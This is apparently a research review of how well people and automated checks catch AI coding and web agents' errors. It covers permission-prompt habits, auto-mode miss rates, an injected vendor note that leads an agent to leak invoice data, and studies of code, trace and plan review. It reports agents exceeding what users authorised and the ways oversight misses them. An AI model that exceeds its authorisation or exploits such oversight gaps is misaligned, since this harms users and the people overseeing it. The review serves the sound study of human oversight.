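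Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. These reports come from cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

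Developers who check an agent's code carefully are not noticeably more careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one of these types without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent said the same, but the difference is too small to be reliable.

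Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line reported approving several types of action less casually.

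These are self-reported habits, and someone who approves a harmless command without close review has not missed an error. Repeated approvals also don't necessarily show what the user wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue.

### Harm in flagged sessions

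Anthropic also compared real sessions with and without auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 out of 10, equivalent to deleting rows from a live database, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions.

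This is useful because the damage was real, whereas the testers' commands never ran. But users chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but verifies each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more chances to delete something important, and their harm rate could be higher even if the person reviews well.

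The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged a different mix of work in each mode. A randomised trial would assign similar tasks to manual approval or auto mode and count the harm in all of them. Without such a trial, the comparison is consistent with Anthropic's experiment but adds only modest support to it.

### When people expect bad requests

In other experiments, people have done much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of those 7 and allowed 94.1 per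 cent of the actions the tasks required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Their catch rate varied a lot by action. Only 4 of the 34 stopped the assistant from phoning the airport to confirm a flight, while 27 stopped it from announcing publicly that the user was travelling. About two-thirds refused each of the other five actions, which included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages. The unrequested call may have seemed helpful. If the call isn't counted as an error, the catch rate rises to 67.6 per cent.

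Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked less of the unrequested activity than the people who had to review every action. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as their rule, and then approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, against 40.3 per cent in the other group. The two groups saw slightly different sets of prompts, so the rules may not have caused the difference. Still, the result does not support the idea that fewer prompts are enough to make people careful.

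In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) changed what the reviewer could see. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A malicious note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

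Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Twenty people used each of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
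| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers' catch rate rose from 45 to 67.5 per cent, though they took longer and refused slightly more safe requests. Most of the gain came from giving them more information. It is uncertain whether moving from the full log to the statement of effect helped, since the result is compatible with no improvement. Sending a file to an auditor is equally routine on all four screens, so a forecast based on the worker's thinking would have given the same catch rate for each, while one based on the reviewer's task would have predicted the improvement.

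scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports similar results on a much larger scale. Players of a browser game made 409,000 timed decisions to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. They missed 11.7 per cent of the obviously destructive commands, but 35 per cent of those that tried to access things like stored passwords and keys. The command they missed most, at 64.7 per cent, ran a script with a familiar name, even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

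Players also blocked safe commands, including 45 per cent of requests to delete a folder of build output, which programmers do all the time. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Because this was a game with points and a countdown, and anyone could play, its catch rates are most useful for comparing one kind of command with another.

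| Experiment | Who reviewed the requests | Bad requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers doing a coding task | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Volunteers judging requests | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of each action | People from outside the software industry | 39% | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players looking for threats | About 34% | About 67% |

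Anthropic's testers had by far the lowest base rate and the lowest catch rate, which is consistent with the prevalence effect. But they also had other work to do, and nobody had told them to look for danger. No experiment here varied only the base rate, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from rarity and how much from the task. Among the other three, the one with the highest base rate had the lowest catch rate, probably because of how well hidden the errors were.

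Players caught 88 per cent of obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 per cent of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. The two sets of commands may have differed somewhat, but the players can hardly have known that much more about shell commands than professional testers. The testers probably didn't read the prompt, or read it without considering whether the command was safe.

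Labelling a step as routine is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a reviewer will catch there. The catch rate in Anthropic's study was low, as one would expect from the proposal to review only judgement steps. But the taxonomy doesn't explain why people catch most of the plain threats in a game and so few during a coding session.

### When the permission is unclear

An automated check is well suited to catching commands that are dangerous in almost any setting. It is harder for the check to judge a normal command when the only question is whether the user meant to allow it here. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests of this kind, all for routine software operations such as restarting a service or cancelling a job. The user's aim was always clear, but the request left some doubt about which items it covered, how far the action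 could reach or how risky it was.

The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode failed to stop 81 per cent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts as 115 missed and 27 caught. Auto mode was not designed to examine some of the actions it missed. Among the 160 actions it did examine, it still missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and wrongly stopped 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones.

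Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17 per cent on real traffic, based on 52 cases in which an agent had overstepped. Ji and colleagues consider this compatible with their 81 per cent, because they wrote their scenarios to be ambiguous and real work contains a different mix of cases. Their result therefore doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in normal use, but it does show that a check can be very good at recognising dangerous commands and poor at identifying what a user has permitted.

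Ji and colleagues also tested an early version. They released their results on 4 April 2026, less than two weeks after auto mode launched as a research preview (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The agent in their test ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since given the check more information about the user's environment. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the check before and after the changes, and the share it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Those attacks covered data theft and other kinds of failure, so the improvement may not extend to ambiguous permissions.

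In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks using hidden instructions succeeded against its models with auto mode on. This is limited evidence for the check, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded when the models ran without it. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He also points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that a check with an 89 per cent catch rate still lets 11 per cent of dangerous actions through.

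Ji and colleagues did not test people on their scenarios, so we don't know whether a human reviewer would have done better. But someone who asks an agent to cancel their old jobs usually knows which jobs are theirs, while the check has to infer this from the request and the surroundings. The user may only need to recognize the jobs, even if an outsider would have to investigate. This knowledge doesn't help if the user approves prompts by habit.

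Auto mode has become the normal way to use Claude Code, and from version 2.1.283 it is the built-in default on every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a health technology company, who doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages to other people.

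Both exceptions depend on an action's consequences rather than on how much thought it requires. People may well pay more attention when the consequences are serious and the prompts are few, but Anthropic and its customers give no catch rate for such reviews, and the testers' 13.6 per cent comes from people who had nothing at stake.

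## How well do people catch agent errors on steps that need judgement?

Reviewers can refuse a dangerous command because it looks dangerous, but much of an agent's other work looks fine even when it is wrong. An agent can write a program that passes its tests but bills a customer incorrectly, or visit all the right web pages and still report the wrong price. To catch such errors, reviewers have to work out what might have gone wrong. The proposal to have people review only judgement steps depends on reviewers being good at this.

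### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote a function from a list of requirements, and the participant could read the code, run it, edit it or question the agent before handing it in. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the tests but broke one of the requirements. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

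Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result, a catch rate of 39 per cent. They easily identified the visible failures, but a catch rate for those would mean little because nobody could hand in a task until its tests passed.

One task asked for a function that totals a member's charges, subtracts refunds and leaves out cancelled charges. The agent's code left out refunds as well as cancelled charges. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would reveal this. Participants had to try a charge followed by an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero, or find the fault by reading the code. Nine of 12 people caught it. Only one of 12 caught a fault in a timetable function, which merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped.

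Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
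| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Nearly everyone did some checking beyond the required tests. But in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, the participant never produced evidence of it. Some asked the agent to check its own code, but that second opinion depends heavily on the first. Once the evidence was on the screen, participants recognised the problem in 30 of 35 cases, so the hard part was deciding what to test. Far more than one in 12 reviewers of the timetable function would probably have caught the fault if a note had suggested testing two back-to-back classes.

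The catch rate rose from 27.8 per cent in the first three tasks to 51.4 per cent in the last three, after participants had seen how well their earlier solutions had done. They didn't check more often, but they were better at recognising defects. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the gain. One participant said the first results made him suspect a trap in the questions.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure. The two groups add up to 13 catches, but the paper reports an overall catch rate of 40 per cent for these 35 defects, which implies 14. With so few tasks, one more catch would make a noticeable difference.

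The overall catch rate is nearly three times that of Anthropic's testers, but this doesn't show that people review judgement steps better. Dissanayake's participants had to deliver correct code, spent several minutes on each task, and met a silent defect in one task out of three. In ordinary work such defects are presumably rarer, and the code is much longer. On the other hand, nobody depended on these functions, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the stakes felt low. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar problem across the field, where most experiments use artificial checking tasks and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee agents at work.

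### Sensible steps and a wrong answer

When an agent searches the web, the reviewer has no tests to run and may have to rely on the agent's trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both the first and second. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser.

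In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

For the second study, participants looked at finished runs and decided whether the answers were correct. They saw one of three summaries, with the full trace also available:

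| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, in order | 39% | 427 s |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 294 s |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 542 s |

Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the questions were. The participants' reasons are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

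A flowchart of an agent's steps is good evidence of its plan but poor evidence that its answer is right. It can show that the agent opened the right website and searched the directory, but not whether it read the page correctly. Someone who knows the task may notice a missing step. One participant realised that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. But if the agent plans well and then misreads a price, the flowchart looks the same as it would for a correct answer. In Reason's terms, a summary of the steps can expose a mistake, which is an error in the plan, while hiding a slip, which is an error in carrying it out.

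Participants also wanted to see the process. With the specification, they went back to the full trace more often, and some complained that the specification presented facts out of context. So for the third study, the team built a display that put the requirements and assumptions beside the trace. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the sentence and screenshot that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this display and half with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

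The new display seemed to help people find errors faster. When they correctly rejected an answer, they took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, probably because they no longer had to search a long trace for the relevant passage. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report this difference as a Hedges' *g* of −0.65, or about two-thirds of the typical spread between results, after a correction for small samples. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. Across all answers, right and wrong, the gain in speed was smaller (*g* = −0.29).

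Accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9 per cent with the ordinary trace to 77.1 per cent with the new display (*g* = 0.18). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with each display. The gain came from wrongly rejecting fewer correct answers, two with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

People's average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 (*g* = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88). The display may have caused this. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. Reviewers were therefore shown some of the agent's errors in a more convincing form, much as the second nurse in a primed check is given the first nurse's answer.

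Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Editing the plan

People who struggle to judge finished work might find it easier to review the plan beforehand. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. The assistant handled six everyday tasks in a simulation, including currency trades, a card payment and a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could approve or change each action as it happened, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

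The table shows how often the assistant got the right result overall and on three of the tasks.

| What the user could change | All six tasks | Currency trades (flawed plan) | Alarm (good plan) | Japan trip (good plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| The actions | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| The plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

In the currency task, the assistant had to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. It put both trades in one step of its plan, but it could carry out only one action per step, so it never made the second trade. Although a tutorial had taught participants about this limit, only about one in ten of those who could edit the plan ended up with the right result. Participants who could change only the actions could not add the missing step.

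Editing did more harm than good when the assistant's plan was already correct. One task was to set an alarm for 7.30 every weekday morning and move Thursday's to eight in the evening. The assistant's plan was correct and succeeded 95 per cent of the time when left alone. Success fell to 75 per cent when people could edit the plan but not the actions. He et al. scored every plan from 1 to 5, and editing lowered the average score on all three tasks that had begun with a perfect plan.

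The harm from editing plans depends on how often the agent's plans are already right. When they nearly always are, users have many more chances to spoil a plan than to improve one. Some of the 39 per cent of plans that Claude Code users reject may also have been better left alone. He and colleagues paid a small bonus for good plans and correct results, which may have encouraged people to make unnecessary edits.

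The plan for the Japan trip was fine, but when carrying it out, the assistant usually picked the first itinerary offered instead of the second, which fitted the request. Reviewing the plan would have come too early to catch this error. Letting people change the actions raised success from 6 to 23 per cent, so they corrected fewer than one in five of the failures, even though they only had to compare the itinerary with the user's request to notice the problem. Across the experiment, the assistant failed on 235 of the 717 tasks that had a top-scoring plan, mostly because it entered a wrong detail or attempted an invalid action.

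Neither kind of involvement made people's trust more accurate. He and colleagues asked participants whether each plan would lead to a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit plans, an average of about 87 per cent trusted the three good plans, and about the same share trusted the three flawed ones. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, since the assistant completed the card payment correctly 78 per cent of the time when left alone. But all the flawed plans were neatly numbered and covered most of the request, and people seem to have judged them by that. Participants who could edit plans were no better at telling good ones from bad. They also found the work more demanding and felt less confident about the plans.

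The study gives little evidence that plan review catches errors, although its participants reviewed requests that someone else had written. A user who knows what they want may spot a misunderstanding that an online worker would miss.

### Slips, rules and reasoning

Reviewers had to think harder in these experiments than when they approved a command, but the agents' errors weren't necessarily failures of reasoning. The table gives the most plausible label for nine of the errors and the main reason to doubt each label.

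| Agent's error | Likely label | Reason for doubt | What reviewers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges back-to-back classes | Slip: one character too many in a comparison | Could be a wrong rule for what counts as an overlap | 1 of 12 caught it |
| Forgets to ignore capital letters when sorting tags | Lapse | Could be a standard sorting rule in the wrong place | 6 of 12 caught it |
| Keeps a machine's first status reading, not its latest | Rule-based mistake | Could be a habit, and so a slip | 4 of 12 caught it |
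| Keeps a member's first listed waitlist request, not the earliest | Rule-based mistake | Could be a habit, and so a slip | 5 of 11 caught it |
| Treats refunds as cancellations | Rule-based mistake | Could be a misunderstanding of refunds | 9 of 12 caught it |
| Drops members who attend more than one class | Rule-based mistake | Could be a wrong mental model of the data | 3 of 12 caught it |
| Estimates a ticket price it can't find | Knowledge-based mistake | Could be a bad rule, such as "fill every gap" | 3 of 6 noticed, none corrected it |
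| Puts two trades in one step | Rule-based mistake | Breaks a rule that exists only in this system | About 1 in 10 plan editors got the right result |
| Picks the wrong itinerary | Slip: takes the first option | Could be a misreading of the request, and so a mistake | Fewer than 1 in 5 failures corrected |

The labels are uncertain because Reason's classification depends on what the person who made the error intended. Dissanayake and colleagues planted the six coding defects, so each label describes what a human programmer who made that error would probably have been doing. The web agent and the planning assistant made their own errors, and their traces include stated reasons, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer.

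Some choices an agent makes are errors for some users but not for others. On an aquarium's website, the web agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State because the box for residents was unticked. For a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, it assumed that they lived in the state. The agent seems to have taken the easiest path each time, and whether that was a mistake depends on where the family lives.

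Even if the labels are right, they explain little about which errors people caught. The four coding errors that look rule-based had catch rates from 25 to 75 per cent. Two of these were almost the same error, in which the agent kept the first entry when the requirements called for another, and their catch rates were fairly similar (33 and 45 per cent). This suggests that the details of an error matter more than its level, though with about a dozen people per task the similarity could be due to chance.

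The estimated ticket price is the only fairly clear knowledge-based mistake in these experiments, so we can't tell from them whether people catch such mistakes more often than others. An experienced programmer could write most of the coding functions by following familiar rules, and booking a repair or setting an alarm is routine for almost anyone. Reviewers did most of the reasoning when they worked out what to test or which part of a trace to doubt.

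### Confidence and expertise

Relying on reviewers to say when they were unsure would have failed in the coding experiment, because people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases where they missed a defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they caught the defect. Learning that some of their earlier solutions were wrong did not significantly change their confidence.

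People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, so a reviewer who always claims to be thorough may be no more careful than others.

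Activity was an even less reliable sign, since the most careful reviewers could look idle to a manager who counted keystrokes. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although part of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They were not typing for 62 per cent of the time on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 43 per cent where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

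Programming skill seemed to help. The six beginners caught 16.7 per cent of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. The beginner and advanced groups were small, and participants rated their own skill, but the trend is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The beginners' confidence was not correspondingly lower. Even the advanced programmers missed more than four in ten defects, although the functions were far simpler than their normal work.

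Experience with AI did not help in the same way. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between using agents often and catching defects. In the planning study, people with more experience of automated assistants trusted the system more and were slightly worse at telling correct results from incorrect ones (a correlation of about −0.2). A good accountant would therefore be a better choice to review ledger codes than a frequent user of agents.

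Moderate experience may not be enough to catch an AI's errors. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, Sánchez reports that moderately experienced radiologists rated only 24.8 per cent of cases correctly when the AI was wrong, much closer to the result for inexperienced radiologists than for very experienced ones. The experimenters had made the AI's first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the drop in accuracy may be steeper than with a system that people already doubted.

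### Experts reviewing work in their own field

Very few researchers have measured how many errors experts catch when they review an agent's work in medicine, law or science. The closest experiment is in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), where a scientific research agent had built a model to predict how mutations affect proteins. The agent's developers generated a paper about this work, planted errors in it that misrepresented the code or the research logs, and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them.

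Four of the researchers had only the paper and the code. Together they reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error. The other four could also question an audit agent, a second AI system with access to the full record of the research. Together they reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched planted errors. Some of the unmatched problems may have been real faults that nobody had planted.

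The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had only four people and the system's own developers ran the test. But the first group's result is striking because these reviewers knew they were looking for errors and had the code to check against. They probably lacked a quick way to compare each claim with what the agent had done. The developers' automated auditors had the same difficulty. In a separate test, the best auditor scored 0.97 out of 1 at identifying altered claims when it had the full record and 0.27 when it had only the report.

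The researchers who had an audit agent questioned what it told them. One disputed an alleged numerical error by pointing to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim. Reviewing with an audit agent differs from reading the paper alone because the software does the searching, while the person decides which questions to ask and whether the answers make sense.

Doctors did well on one easily recognisable error. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes six physicians who edited notes drafted by a language model, which was not an agent. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented statement, that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five of the six physicians removed it and the least experienced one left it in, but a single error can't establish a catch rate.

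Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that contained invented citations in *Who Checks the Citations?*. Looking up a case is routine for a lawyer, so these errors got through because nobody checked, or because the person filing had no lawyer and perhaps no access to a legal database. Nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing, so we can't tell what share they caught.

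Missing material is harder to find than invented material. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a reviewer can check a citation against the record, but nothing in a legal draft shows that the tool overlooked the case that should have decided the matter. The reviewer can discover this only by redoing the research. Similarly, the web agent's reviewers could confirm the prices it had found but not whether it had missed a better source. Whether an agent fails to look somewhere because of a lapse or a knowledge-based mistake, the reviewer has the same trouble detecting the omission.

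Experts can recognise faulty reasoning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), human specialists assessed two projects that agents had carried out. Their main objections were that the agents drew sweeping conclusions from limited experiments in one project and never made clear why the central idea mattered in the other. Both are knowledge-based mistakes, and a reviewer would need to know the field to spot them. There was no list of known errors to check these objections against, so we can't tell what the specialists missed.

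Sometimes a reviewer can't detect a problem by checking one piece of work alone. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes AI agents that took on opposing personas, analysed the same data and reached opposite conclusions. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, who did not know that an AI had produced the analyses, made 120 judgements on 40 of them and found analyses on both sides free of major errors. A researcher could therefore steer an agent towards a preferred answer using only methods that a reviewer would accept. An expert might be right to approve the resulting analysis on its merits, and would need to see the analyses that reached the opposite conclusion to know that anything was wrong.

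## Do other features of a step predict missed errors better?

The level of thinking can't explain why people caught 88 per cent of the obviously destructive commands in a browser game but refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones in Anthropic's coding sessions. The experiments suggest five other features that might explain the gap: whether the error is visible, how much work a proper check takes, how often the agent is wrong, how well the reviewer knows the field, and whether the reviewer has evidence that didn't come from the agent. Research on automation adds a sixth, how much of the work the machine has done before a person looks at it.

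### The chance of a catch and its value

Stakes and reversibility often appear on the same list, but they affect something else. A wrong account number is no easier to see because the bank can't recall the payment. It is only more important to see it. The two ideas fit together roughly like this:

value of one review = error rate × catch rate × harm avoided − cost of the review

The cost includes the reviewer's time and any good actions the reviewer wrongly refuses.

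Suppose an agent deletes the wrong customer's records once in every 1,000 deletions, at a cost of $50,000 each time, and a reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of these errors. Each review then prevents an average of $6.80 of harm, before subtracting the cost of the review. The same agent gets one refund in ten wrong. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of those errors, but the company can usually correct a wrong refund later, so each catch saves only $40 and each review prevents an average of $2.40 of harm. Reviewing a deletion therefore prevents nearly three times as much harm as reviewing a refund, even though the reviewer is more than four times as likely to catch a refund error.

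An automated check on deletions can make the refund review worth more than the deletion review. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands that the check would have let through. If a check already inspects the deletions and the reviewer adds as little, each deletion review is worth about 28 cents. The refund review keeps its full value as long as no program can judge refunds. The formula's catch rate should therefore count only the share of errors that the reviewer stops and the check would miss.

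The two halves of the formula aren't fully independent. People solving mazes relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake, so high stakes can also raise the catch rate. The error rate determines how many errors there are to catch, and it also seems to affect what share of them people notice.

### How much the machine has already done

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a different way to divide up automated work in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all. For example, software for expense claims might collect the receipts, flag an unusually large claim, recommend refusing it, or refuse it and tell the employee.

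These stages occur at different Rasmussen levels. Paying a mileage claim requires applying a known rule and settling an unusual claim requires reasoning, but both involve gathering facts, interpreting them, deciding and acting.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. People performed better with more automation while it worked, but coped worse when it failed. The losses were most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. This suggests that a screen that sets out the evidence is safer for a reviewer than one that also recommends an answer, because a reviewer given a recommendation can skip the analysis.

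Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that this applied to skilled work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they looked for the same pattern among licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator and didn't find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the prediction. It therefore remains unclear whether the pattern holds for failures in complex work, which are the cases that matter for a reviewer.

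The stages also don't help much to distinguish one pipeline step from another, because an agent usually carries out all four within a single step. They are more useful for designing what the reviewer sees. Hossain and colleagues limited their best-performing approval screen to analysis. It shows what sending the file would do but doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to make that judgement. They didn't test a version that included a verdict, so we don't know whether leaving it out helped.

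### The predictors side by side

The table compares each feature with the results of experiments with agents. "Level of thinking" means the level a competent worker would need to do the step.

| Feature of the step | What it predicts | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of thinking | People catch more errors in judgement work than in routine commands | 39% of silent code defects; 13.6% of dangerous commands in coding sessions, but 88% of destructive ones in a game | Poor |
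| Visible sign of an error | People catch plain errors more often than disguised ones | 88% against 65% in the game, but testers in coding sessions missed most plain ones | Good if people are looking |
| Cost of checking | Gathering the evidence on one screen raises the catch rate | Hossain and colleagues: up from 45% to 76%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: 54% with either display | Mixed |
| Base rate | People catch more where errors are common | 13.6% with one bad command per session; 45 to 67% where a third to a half of requests were bad | Fits, but the tasks also differed |
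| Expertise | People who know the field catch more | 17%, 39% and 57% for beginner, intermediate and advanced programmers | Good, in small groups |
| Independent evidence | Records from outside the agent's own account help | Researchers matched 1 planted error without the full record, and 14 with help from an agent that had it | Good, in small groups |
| Stage of automation | People miss more once the agent recommends an action | No experiment varied it | Untested |

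No single feature explains everything in the table, probably because a reviewer has to do several things to catch an error. They have to look, the look has to expose the error, and they have to recognise it. Treating these as successive chances gives:

catch rate = chance of looking × chance that looking exposes the error × chance of recognising it

Suppose a user reads only one permission prompt in five. Reading a plain command always exposes the danger, and the user recognises it nine times in ten, so the catch rate is 18 per cent. Now suppose a programmer checks every function, but chooses a test that exposes the defect only 45 per cent of the time. If the programmer also recognises an exposed defect nine times in ten, the catch rate is about 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the real results for dangerous commands and silent defects. Both rates are low, but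 for different reasons. Better tests would not help the user, who skips most prompts, and a reminder to pay attention would do little for the programmer, who already checks every function.

The other features mostly affect one or two factors in this product. People look less carefully when errors are rare or checking is tedious. A visible sign or an independent record makes checking more likely to expose the error. Expertise helps people recognise an error, and in the coding experiment it probably also helped them decide what to test.

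Rasmussen's levels are not in the formula, although they tend to correlate with everything that is. Agents often make fewer errors on routine steps, and reviewers get through those steps faster. On judgement steps, errors are often harder to see and take longer to check. We can therefore learn little about the level of thinking from the gap between the 13.6 per cent and the 39 per cent. That gap is also only about 25 points, whereas catch rates for dangerous commands alone differ by 74 points.

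An experiment could separate these explanations by planting equally visible errors in routine and judgement tasks and varying how common the errors are in each. If the level of thinking still predicted missed errors when the base rate, time and evidence were the same, the taxonomy would add information that those features don't provide. None of the agent experiments did this.

The taxonomy works better if its levels describe the reviewer's task, because it then correctly predicts that a better screen should help. But this is almost the same as predicting from how much effort checking takes, which a designer can estimate without separating rule-following from reasoning.

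### Where people may still be ahead

There is a stronger case for using the taxonomy to predict where human reviewers can improve on automated checks. On plain commands, reviewers added almost nothing to Anthropic's automated check. If automated checks are much worse at detecting errors in steps that require reasoning, a reviewer who catches only a modest share of those errors could still be worth having.

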